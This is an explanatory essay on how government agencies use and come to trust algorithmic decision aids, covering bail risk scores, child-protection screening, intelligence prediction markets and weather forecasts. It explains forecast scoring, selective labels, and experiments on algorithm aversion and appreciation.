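# How Governments Have Treated Algorithmic and Forecasting Tools, and What It Shows About Trust in Machine Advice

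## What counts as machine advice and as trust in it

Machine advice in government is a prediction or recommendation that an official gets from a fixed rule or a computer model and uses in making a decision. Most of the risk scores that courts use rest on ordinary statistics, not machine learning, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). The rule can be so simple that a clerk could work it out on paper, as with the best-documented American risk score. Weather models need some of the largest computers in existence. Both kinds of tool are decision aids, meaning that they supply a number or a suggestion and the official makes the decision.

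Officials have used decision aids for decades, and accuracy alone evidently does not decide which ones an institution comes to trust. Emergency managers routinely plan around computer weather forecasts. But a forecasting market inside the US intelligence agencies lost its funding in 2020 because no agency would take it over, even though its past predictions had held up when researchers scored them against events.

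### Four settings

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a person under arrest may go home before trial, and on what conditions. Many US courts give the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that ranks people by their predicted chance of a bad outcome. *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, the organisation that trains courts to use the tool, lists its nine factors, which cover age, the current charge, pending charges, past convictions, past jail or prison sentences and missed court dates. Public point tables turn these into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for a new violent arrest. Judges need not follow the PSA's recommendation, according to Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*.

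Child-protection hotlines receive reports of suspected abuse or neglect, and a call screener, with a supervisor, decides which ones to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. It uses the county's administrative records to produce a score from 1 to 20. For some high and low scores, the software also pre-selects a decision, according to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software pre-selects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it pre-selects no investigation. Supervisors regularly change these defaults, but they have to act to do so. The investigator who visits the family never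 sees the score.

Intelligence analysts write assessments for policymakers of what foreign governments and armed groups may do. From 2010 to 2020, US analysts could also consult the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), a classified market on which staff traded forecasts for points. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) explains how to read such a market, using the example of an option that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a given date. If the option trades at $0.60, the traders collectively put the chance at about 60 percent. People make the judgements, but the market combines them, and the reader receives a number with no argument attached, much as a judge does. Analysts could leave the number out of their reports, and nearly all did.

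During storms and floods, emergency managers decide whether to open shelters, close roads and advise evacuation. They receive forecasts that meteorologists base on numerical weather prediction, in which a computer uses physical equations to calculate the future state of the atmosphere from its present one. Managers can disregard a warning without overriding a default action, but within days the whole county knows whether the storm came.

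### Prediction and recommendation

To turn a prediction, which gives the chance that something will happen, into a recommendation, which names an action, somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the PSA's scores do not themselves recommend release or detention; local officials write a matrix that matches scores to conditions of release. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the version in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a fixed formula combined the scores with other considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without depositing money.

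Suppose two counties use the same score, and each has a defendant with a 20 percent chance of missing court. One recommends release and the other cash bail. They agree on the risk but disagree about how to weigh a missed hearing against a person's time in jail, which no amount of data can settle.

An override, a decision that departs from a tool's recommendation, is therefore ambiguous. A judge who releases a defendant against the recommendation may think the defendant is safer than the score implies, or may agree with the score but accept more risk than the county's formula allows. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found a way to separate these explanations in a study of one US city, which NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone did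 not make a judge look like a bad predictor.

### Three questions about accuracy

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research on courts by three questions that people tend to conflate in public debate: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than the official would unaided, and whether decisions improve once the official has it. They stress that answering one question does not settle the others, and the evidence supports this.

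People with high pretrial scores miss court or face a new arrest more often than people with low ones. It is less clear whether the scores predict better than judges do. In the city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, about 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10 percent did better. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have misclassified more defendants than the judge's own decisions did, largely because the PSA recommended cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble. The two studies concern different tools and use different methods, and both have to deal with the problem of selective labels, which is that no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

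Judges and tools also work from different information. A score uses only what has been recorded, such as age and past convictions. A judge has that too, but also responds to other things, some informative and some noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. An official can improve on the score by using good information that it lacks, but will do worse than the score by reacting to noise.

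Whether advice improves decisions is a separate question. Ben-Michael and colleagues randomised which cases came to the judge with the PSA attached, and found the same rate of misclassification with it as without it. A judge may set good advice aside, follow it in the wrong cases, or learn little from it. The last is a real possibility with the PSA because, according to APPR, it uses information judges normally consider anyway, so any gain has to come from weighing that information better. Meteorologists similarly distinguish a forecast's quality from its value. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international body of weather scientists, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps almost nobody.

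### Trust, reliance and adoption

People use "trust" to mean a feeling, an action or a policy. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work builds on, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it shows in how much seeing the advice changes an official's decision.

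An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it because nothing else is available. People can also agree with advice without relying on it. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases with the PSA and 69.9 percent without it, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the advice.

Adoption happens at the level of the organisation, when an agency pays for a tool, writes it into procedure and trains staff on it. Once that practice has settled, it can be called institutional trust. According to APPR's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions in a 2019 survey used a pretrial assessment tool. That figure measures adoption and doesn't show whether any judge decided a case differently. With the ICPM, by contrast, thousands of staff made forecasts, but no agency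 built the results into its regular reports.

People can trust a tool more or less than it deserves, and Lee and See give an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that its automated navigation had failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of using them. Researchers call the first error misuse and the second disuse. The form of misuse that matters most for officials is automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's advice when other evidence should have prevailed. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs at least as well.

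Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and argue that questionnaires about trust do not show whether people relied on a system appropriately. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions work well when the tool gives an answer, such as a diagnosis, that later proves right or wrong, but they fit risk scores badly. If a score puts a defendant's chance of a new arrest at 20 percent and the police arrest the defendant again, that does not make the score wrong, because one in five people with that score should be arrested again. Judging whether the scores are accurate requires the outcomes of many cases.

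### Scoring predictions

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. Meteorologists call this property reliability. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau in this way. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained about half the time. The forecasts were informative, since rain was more frequent when the stated chance was higher, but these high probabilities were too high.

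Calibration is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. Brier's paper proposed a score that rewards both calibration and the willingness to commit. In the form most people now use, the Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

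$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. In an invented example, two forecasters each give the chance of rain on the same five days.

| Day | Rain? | Forecaster A | Squared gap | Forecaster B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
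| 2 | No | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Brier score (mean) | | | 0.124 | | 0.200 |

Both forecasters favoured the correct outcome on four of the five days, so they tie on the number of correct calls. A has the better Brier score because B was certain it would rain on day 5 and it stayed dry. But five forecasts prove very little. If it had rained that day, B would have scored a perfect 0 and A 0.084, putting B ahead.

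Lower scores are better under this rule, and exaggerating a forecast raises its expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 percent. Stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest of any forecast, while rounding up to certainty gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles every figure above. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version was used.

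Researchers on court tools mostly report the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots a tool's hits against its false alarms at every possible cut-off between "low risk" and "high risk". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to miss court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. Random scoring gets 0.5 and perfect ordering gets 1. The AUC avoids a problem with the percentage of correct predictions, which can be high even for a useless tool. If fewer than 5 percent of defendants reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time.

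For pretrial tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six instruments, including the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. An AUC of 0.70 means that if we compare a person who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, the tool gives the first a higher risk score about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Scores this accurate are useful for estimating risk across a group but are weak evidence about what one person will do.

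AUC also doesn't measure calibration. Forecaster A gave both rainy days a higher chance of rain than any of the three dry days, so its AUC is 1. Halving all of A's forecasts would leave their order, and so the AUC, unchanged, but would worsen the Brier score from 0.124 to 0.181. A judge who reads a score as a probability also needs it to be calibrated, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies measure calibration.

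### What each kind of evidence can tell us

Validation studies and long verification records compare many past predictions with what happened, so they can establish that a tool predicts well if someone observed the outcomes. Forecasting tournaments ask everyone the same questions and rank the answers by a common score. They are good at showing who predicts better on the questions the organisers chose, but they do not show whether anyone acted on the forecasts.

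Experiments with hypothetical cases can isolate the effect of advice on a judgement because the researcher controls everything the participant sees, but they are less realistic. Participants usually get a few clean, relevant facts, whereas a judge gets police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments. The participants were also novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Field trials randomise real cases and show most directly whether decisions improve, but only for one tool in one place. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count the Dane County trial as the first of its kind with judges.

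Case records cover far more decisions than any trial and show how often officials depart from a tool. They rarely show why, and they cannot by themselves show what the official would have done without it. Researchers have to ask officials for their reasons. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the neglected forecasting market, but concede that people who knew the platform at first hand probably do not represent intelligence staff as a whole. Programme histories can explain why an agency kept or dropped a tool, but it is hard to tell the decisive cause from the incidental ones when studying one agency at a time. Surveys reach many more officials than interviews can and record what they think of a tool, or whether their office has one, but they capture poorly how officials use it day to day.

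## Why some track records can be checked and others cannot

An agency can learn whether to trust a source of advice only if someone can compare its past predictions with what happened, often enough to tell skill from luck. Anyone with a rain gauge can check a forecast of tomorrow's rain within a day. Checking a prediction that a government will fall within ten years can take the full ten years, and people may disagree about what counts as falling. Psychologists worked out much of the theory while studying the related question of when to trust an experienced professional's judgement.

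### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman became known for experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong. Gary Klein studied experts such as fire commanders, who can often sense that a building is about to collapse. They expected to disagree about expert judgement, but after several years of discussion they agreed on two conditions for trusting it, which they set out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The first is that the environment has validity, meaning that cues a person could in principle notice have a stable relationship with what happens next. The second is that the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. The article reviews earlier studies and reports no new experiment.

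A nurse on a newborn ward can meet both conditions, because infections have early signs and a blood test soon confirms or refutes her suspicion. A stock trader does not meet the validity condition, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. The two conditions are connected because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

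Shanteau (1992) had reached a similar view in *Competence in experts* by asking why researchers disagreed so much about experts. Researchers who found experts poor had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found them impressive had mostly studied people who work on static subjects, such as physicists. In his review, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein think this is true of most professions. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail.

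The best-known evidence about political experts comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events from highly educated specialists and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Tetlock's finding does not establish this, since poor methods could also explain the specialists' results. The Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2010 to 2015, later identified people who forecast political events consistently well.

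Robin Hogarth added that experience can teach the wrong lesson. His example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms were clear. The physician felt each patient's tongue and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because his hands were carrying the disease from patient to patient. Hogarth called such environments "wicked", and used "kind" for those that give plentiful, accurate feedback on people's judgements.

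Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more exact by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which they apply the lesson. For example, a personnel manager might use a test to choose staff. The environment is kind if past applicants resemble present ones and the manager saw how all of them performed, even if the test is imperfect and performance varies at random. It is wicked if the manager saw only the people who passed, if the pool of applicants has since changed, or if the people who passed also got better mentors. More data reduces random error but may not help with a systematic mismatch. The framework classifies environments and gives examples, but it does not measure how kind a given job is.

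### Where machines do better than people

These theories are about how a person learns from experience, but an agency deciding whether to trust a tool has a similar problem. It needs outcomes that follow predictions often and soon (feedback frequency) and that everyone can agree on (outcome verifiability). Without these, the people using a tool have trouble telling whether it is accurate.

Unfortunately, the tools with the most to offer are often in this situation. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 comparisons between professional judgement and mechanical prediction, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The mechanical method was better in 63, the professionals were better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. They argue that machines do better mainly where cues are weak, but also in highly predictable work, where people's attention lapses. A statistical method is more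 likely than a person to find weak cues, and it uses them the same way every time.

People are much less consistent than algorithms. In one study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles. The researcher fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements, then tested the clinicians and the models on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, which must be because the clinicians applied their own rules inconsistently.

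A tool with this kind of advantage is still often wrong, only somewhat less often than a person, and it rarely catches something obvious that an expert has missed. An official is therefore unlikely to notice the advantage from a few memorable cases, so someone has to count the tool's errors and the experts' errors over many cases.

### Small samples, rare events, late and disputed outcomes

The counting takes longer than most people expect. Suppose that two forecasters answer the same questions and one has a Brier score that is better by 0.02 on average. On each question we can subtract one forecaster's squared gap from the other's, and suppose that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the better forecaster, with a test that would wrongly find a difference between two equal forecasters only 5 percent of the time. The number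 of forecasts needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.960 + 0.842) \times 0.2}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 785$$

where 1.960 comes from the 5 percent error rate and 0.842 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Someone who makes one forecast a day gets there in a little over two years. An analyst who answers 20 questions a year needs 39 years. If the real gap is 0.01, the number quadruples to about 3,140.

The formula also assumes that the forecasts are independent. Twenty questions about the same war provide much less evidence than 20 independent forecasts, because one turn of events could settle most of them. Daily weather forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a wet spell can last a week.

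Track records are even harder to check when the predicted event is rare. Suppose one model puts the chance of a child's death at 1 in 1,000 for a certain kind of case, and another puts it at 1 in 200, five times as high. Among 100 such cases, the chance of seeing no deaths is 90 percent if the first model is right and 61 percent if the second is. A county that sees 100 such cases in a year and no deaths has learned very little about which model to believe.

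Long delays reduce the number of scored predictions and make the record go out of date. By the time the outcomes arrive, the agency may have revised the tool or be dealing with different people. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a local university that lowers its admission standards, so the strongest candidates no longer apply for a job. The personnel manager doesn't know this and keeps relying on experience with a different group. Professionals who make long-term predictions can also gain false confidence from their short-term successes. According to Kahneman and Klein, an intelligence analyst may get ample feedback on near-term judgements, while feedback on failed long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous."

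Another difficulty is that some outcomes remain disputed however long one waits. Court records show whether a defendant appeared, but no record reliably shows whether the defendant committed a new crime, so researchers have to use a substitute. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list both rearrest and new conviction among the outcomes that criminal risk tools predict. The two measures can differ for the same person, and rearrest also depends on where the police are looking. In child protection, two careful investigators may disagree about whether a home is neglectful. In foreign affairs, there is no agreed test of a forecast that a regime will become "unstable" unless someone wrote one down in advance.

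### Decisions that hide or change the outcome

Even with many cases and clear outcomes, an official's decision may remove the evidence needed to check it. This is called the selective labels problem. Let $D_i = 1$ if a judge requires cash bail from defendant $i$, and $D_i = 0$ if the judge grants a signature bond. Let $Y_i(0)$ be 1 if the defendant would miss court after a signature bond and 0 if not, and define $Y_i(1)$ the same way for cash bail. Each defendant has both values, but the court sees only $Y_i(D_i)$, the outcome under the judge's actual decision.

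If the right decision is a signature bond for everyone who would turn up without a deposit, and cash bail for the rest, then the judge's rate of error is

$$R = P(D=0,\ Y(0)=1) + P(D=1,\ Y(0)=0)$$

The court can count the people who got a signature bond and missed court, but not the people who had to post cash bail and would have come without it. This is true even of those who paid and went home, because nobody saw how they would have behaved without the deposit. The judge's total error rate therefore can't be calculated from court records, and neither can the error rate of a tool that recommends cash bail for some of the same people.

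Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that an experiment can still recover the difference between two error rates. The second term in each error rate equals the share of all defendants who would have turned up, minus the share who got a signature bond and did turn up. If researchers randomly choose which cases get the tool's advice, the share who would have turned up is the same, on average, with and without advice, so it cancels when they subtract one error rate from the other.

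In an invented example, judges without the tool grant signature bonds to 70 of every 100 defendants, and 56 of those people come to court while 14 do not. With the tool, judges grant 75 signature bonds, and 61 people come while 14 do not. If $N$ is the unknown number per 100 who would have come after a signature bond, judges make $N - 56 + 14 = N - 42$ errors without the tool and $N - 61 + 14 = N - 47$ with it. The tool prevents five errors per 100 defendants whatever $N$ is, but the total with the tool could be anywhere from 14 to 39, depending on how many of the people who got cash bail would have come after a signature bond. Without random assignment, researchers have to assume that the cases with and without advice differ only in ways recorded in the data.

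Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome used to check it. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 families a 40 percent chance of serious harm to a child if nobody steps in. Caseworkers respond by visiting all 100 families, which lowers the chance to 10 percent. About ten children come to harm instead of 40, so the warning looks like a false alarm even though it helped prevent harm. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.18. A rival model that gave every family a 10 percent chance would score 0.09, although it badly understated the danger the families faced before the visits.

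Nobody can correct this by reading the record more carefully, because the model predicted $Y(0)$ and the visits produced $Y(1)$. The same problem arises when a government deters an invasion that its analysts had rightly called likely. A hurricane forecast is easier to check because an evacuation saves lives without changing the storm's path, so forecasters can compare the predicted track with the actual one.

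### Overrides that hide their own mistakes

When an official overrules a tool, the evidence that would have shown who was right can disappear. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study a decision maker who supervises a machine over a long series of cases. Its example is deciding whether to perform a biopsy. Deciding whether to send an investigator to a family's home has much the same structure.

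1. Each case either needs action or does not. The official forms a view and the machine makes a recommendation, and both are sometimes wrong.
2. The machine is either better or worse than the official. The official does not know which, and holds a belief $b$, the probability that it is better.
3. The official combines the two opinions, giving the machine's more weight the higher $b$ is, and acts if the chance that the case needs action is above a fixed threshold.
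4. If the official acts, the truth comes out and the official updates $b$ by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the official does not act, nobody learns the truth and $b$ stays as it was.

This example uses invented numbers to show what can go wrong. Suppose that 5 percent of cases need action, and that the official acts whenever the chance that a case needs action is at least 5 percent. The better kind of machine flags 90 percent of the cases that need action and 10 percent of those that do not. The worse kind flags 60 and 30 percent, and the official working alone flags 75 and 20 percent. When the two disagree, the official follows the machine if $b$ is above about 60 percent and their own judgment if $b$ is below about 38 percent. In between, the official acts if either of them flags the case.

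If the machine is the better kind, then in 1,000 cases it correctly flags 45 of the 50 that need action and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Each correct alarm multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 1.5 (90 divided by 60), and each false alarm divides them by 3. An official who starts out 90 percent sure that the machine is better will be only 50 percent sure after two false alarms in a row, and over many cases the false alarms outweigh the correct ones. The 855 cases in which the machine rightly advised against action would have more than restored the official's confidence, but the official never looked into them.

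Once $b$ has fallen far enough, the official goes back to relying on their own judgement. Over 1,000 cases, they will then act on 190 that needed nothing, and in 171 of those the machine will have advised against acting. This makes the machine look good again, so $b$ rises until the official begins acting on its alarms and sees its errors once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends when few enough cases need action, which with the numbers above means fewer than about 23 percent.

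When action is usually needed, the danger is that the official will trust a bad machine. Suppose that 70 percent of cases need action, and that an official with a threshold of 70 percent follows the worse kind of machine. In 1,000 cases the official sees 420 justified actions and 90 needless ones, which on balance raises $b$. The machine also misses 280 cases that needed action, but nobody finds out about them. With these accuracy figures, an official can become certain that the worse machine is the better one whenever more than about 58 percent of cases need action. An official who starts out sceptical enough will instead act on their own judgement and may discover the machine's faults.

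Bail decisions fit the model if we treat release as the action, because only release reveals whether a defendant would come to court and stay out of trouble. Most would, so action is usually right, and the risk is misplaced trust in the tool. A tool that recommends detaining too many people would look fine to a judge who followed it, because most of the people released would do well and the judge would not see how the others would have behaved.

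The result depends on the official learning nothing from cases in which they took no action, though an ideal reasoner would learn from them. In the example with 5 percent of cases needing action, the better machine flags 14 percent of all cases and the worse one about 32 percent, so the official could tell them apart by counting flags. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* assumes that the official fails to use such evidence, and calls this failure a verification bias. Whether child-protection supervisors or judges have this bias would need to be tested.

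The model still offers an explanation for overrides that does not involve prejudice against machines. ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, states in its announcement, *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), that systematic overriding does not necessarily come from algorithm aversion. Under the model, one remedy is to investigate a random sample of the cases that both the official and the machine would dismiss. A hotline or an inspectorate could do this, but a court would find it much harder to release people at random.

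An organisation can also stop collecting evidence too soon to judge a tool. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which managers drop a new process after an early bad result and so never find out whether it would have worked. The same can happen when an agency abandons a tool after one notorious failure.

### Incentives, blame and legitimacy

The argument so far depends on officials being willing to rely on good advice when they can recognise it. One could argue instead that feedback matters little and that officials accept or reject tools out of self-interest. A judge who releases someone who then commits a murder may be on the front page, while a judge who jails a harmless person hears no more about it. An agency may buy a risk score mainly to have something to point to after a disaster. The public may also consider it wrong to jail a person because of a statistic about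 other people, and better calibration wouldn't answer that objection.

Kahneman and Klein partly support this view. They observe that few people enjoy being replaced by an algorithm, and that officials and managers often resist even methods that leave them in charge, "for both good and bad reasons." Kahneman usually sees this resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees it as a reason to doubt the methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges may be weighing deterrence and retribution as well as risk.

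Kahneman's early career suggests that good feedback may not be enough to correct misplaced confidence. As a young officer in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. The training school sent back statistics showing that his assessments were practically worthless, but he felt just as certain about each new candidate. This is one man's recollection, but the feedback was about as clear as an organisation can make it.

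The two explanations are hard to separate within a single setting because people are blamed for the errors that others can see. A judge will worry about the defendants they released whether they learn only from visible outcomes or fear only visible mistakes. The same problem arises in lending, where Kahneman and Klein report that algorithms have largely replaced loan officers, with fairer and faster decisions. Lenders find out who defaulted, as the feedback theory requires, but they also have a strong incentive to decide well because they lose money on every default.

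To separate the explanations, we need cases where a tool has a checkable record but nobody gains by using it, or where somebody gains by using a tool whose record cannot be checked. In the United States, the intelligence agencies' prediction market had a checkable record and lost its funding, while many courts adopted pretrial risk tools whose records are missing many outcomes. Both cases support the rival view that organisations adopt tools when somebody gains by using them, but they are weaker evidence about whether people rely on the tools' advice.

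### Predictions for five settings

None of these theorists made predictions specifically about public agencies, so the table's last two columns are inferences from their arguments. The fourth column assumes that officials trust what they can check, and the fifth assumes that they mainly respond to incentives, blame and legitimacy.

| Setting | When and how clearly outcomes arrive | What the decision does to the evidence | If feedback matters most | If incentives matter most |
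|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Within days, from instruments | Evacuation changes the harm but leaves the storm alone | Officials rely on forecasts more as they gain experience | Reliance is high because ignoring a warning is hard to defend after a disaster |
| Bail | Weeks or months; missed hearings are clear, new crimes less so | Detention hides what the defendant would have done | Judges' reliance has little to do with the tool's accuracy, and a tool that is too harsh may keep their trust | Judges override mostly towards detention, especially after a publicised crime |
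| Child protection | Months or years, often with disagreement about what happened | Screening out a call hides the outcome; a visit may change it | Screeners neither ignore the score nor settle on following it | Screeners investigate low-scoring families when a mistake would be public |
| Inspections | Often the same day, if an inspector goes | Sites without a visit produce no evidence | Trust grows where the agency also inspects some sites at random | Inspectors resist any tool that reduces their discretion, however well it predicts |
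| Geopolitics | Months to decades; often a matter of wording | Policy may prevent the event that analysts predicted | Analysts trust forecasts only on short-term questions with a clear test | Even a good record goes unused if no one's job requires them to consult it |

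## Experiments with hypothetical cases

Psychologists who build a forecasting task around past events know every outcome, whatever people decide, and can tell participants within seconds how they did. Theories of feedback are therefore easiest to test in the laboratory. Two groups of researchers ran such tests a few years apart and seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether people accept advice from a machine.

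### After people see the tool make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments with 2,367 people for *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They predicted how successful past MBA students had been relative to their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Some participants practised on 15 students and saw both their own results and the model's. Others saw only their own results or only the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

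The model was the better choice in every condition, but people who had seen its results chose it less often than people who had not. The pattern held when online participants ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which people's average error was nearly twice the model's. It also held when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. The effect varied considerably in size. Calculated from the test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report, the correlation between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model is 0.38 in the admissions experiment and between 0.12 and 0.23 in the others that had a control group.

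Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 83 percent saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had not seen its results, although in one experiment this difference could have been due to chance. The verification bias described by de Véricourt and Gurkan cannot be the reason, because participants learned the outcome of every practice forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people forgive human errors more readily than a model's. In the admissions experiment, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

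Part of that fall in confidence was justified. In one of the airline experiments, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had watched it expected about 15, and the true figure was 6. The choice was still a mistake because the alternative did worse, ranking about 2 states exactly right. An official who expects a risk score to be nearly perfect will be disappointed by any real one.

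### Before people see the tool make mistakes

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people moved towards advice instead of asking them to choose a forecaster. Each participant made an estimate, received advice and then estimated again. The weight on advice is

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

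so someone who guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 156.5 has a weight of 0.5. All participants in an experiment received the same numbers, and only the label changed. Half read that the advice came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. Both labels were true, since the algorithm simply averaged other people's estimates.

| Task | People | Weight on "human" advice | Weight on "algorithm" advice |
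|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The gaps in the weight-guessing and attraction tasks are a little over 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small to medium effect. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a society for the study of judgement, to predict the attraction result. On average, these researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

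People gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, but still too little. In a follow-up with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice came from 314 people's estimates. The best policy was to give the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1, because an average of 314 guesses is more accurate than almost anyone's own guess. Participants gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so the algorithm's advice fell further short of its best weight.

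The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In the 2015 experiments, the control groups, who had seen no forecasts, either preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues point out that other authors often cite the 2015 paper as proof that people generally dislike algorithms, which it does not claim.

Logg and colleagues also showed that people's willingness to rely on an algorithm depends on whose judgement it would replace. They reused the airline task and had 403 people choose whether their pay would depend on the model's estimate or a person's. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent chose the model, compared with 66 percent when it was their own. Both groups were equally confident in the model, but people were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. The second comparison is the relevant one for public agencies,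 because the official who reads a risk score usually weighs it against their own judgement.

### Letting people adjust the advice

People may reject a model because they cannot step in when it looks wrong. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same researchers as the 2015 experiments, tested whether a little control would make people more willing to use one. Participants learned the model's average error, then again chose between their own forecasts and the model's. Some of those who chose the model could change its forecasts within limits.

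| Task and sample | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose it when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 73% if they could overrule 10 of 20 forecasts; 76% if they could move each by up to 10 percentiles |
| States' airline passengers, 1,040 people online | 47% | 77% if they could overrule 10 of 20 forecasts; 75% if they could move each by up to 5 ranks |
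| Students' test scores, 816 people online | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% if they could move each by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles |

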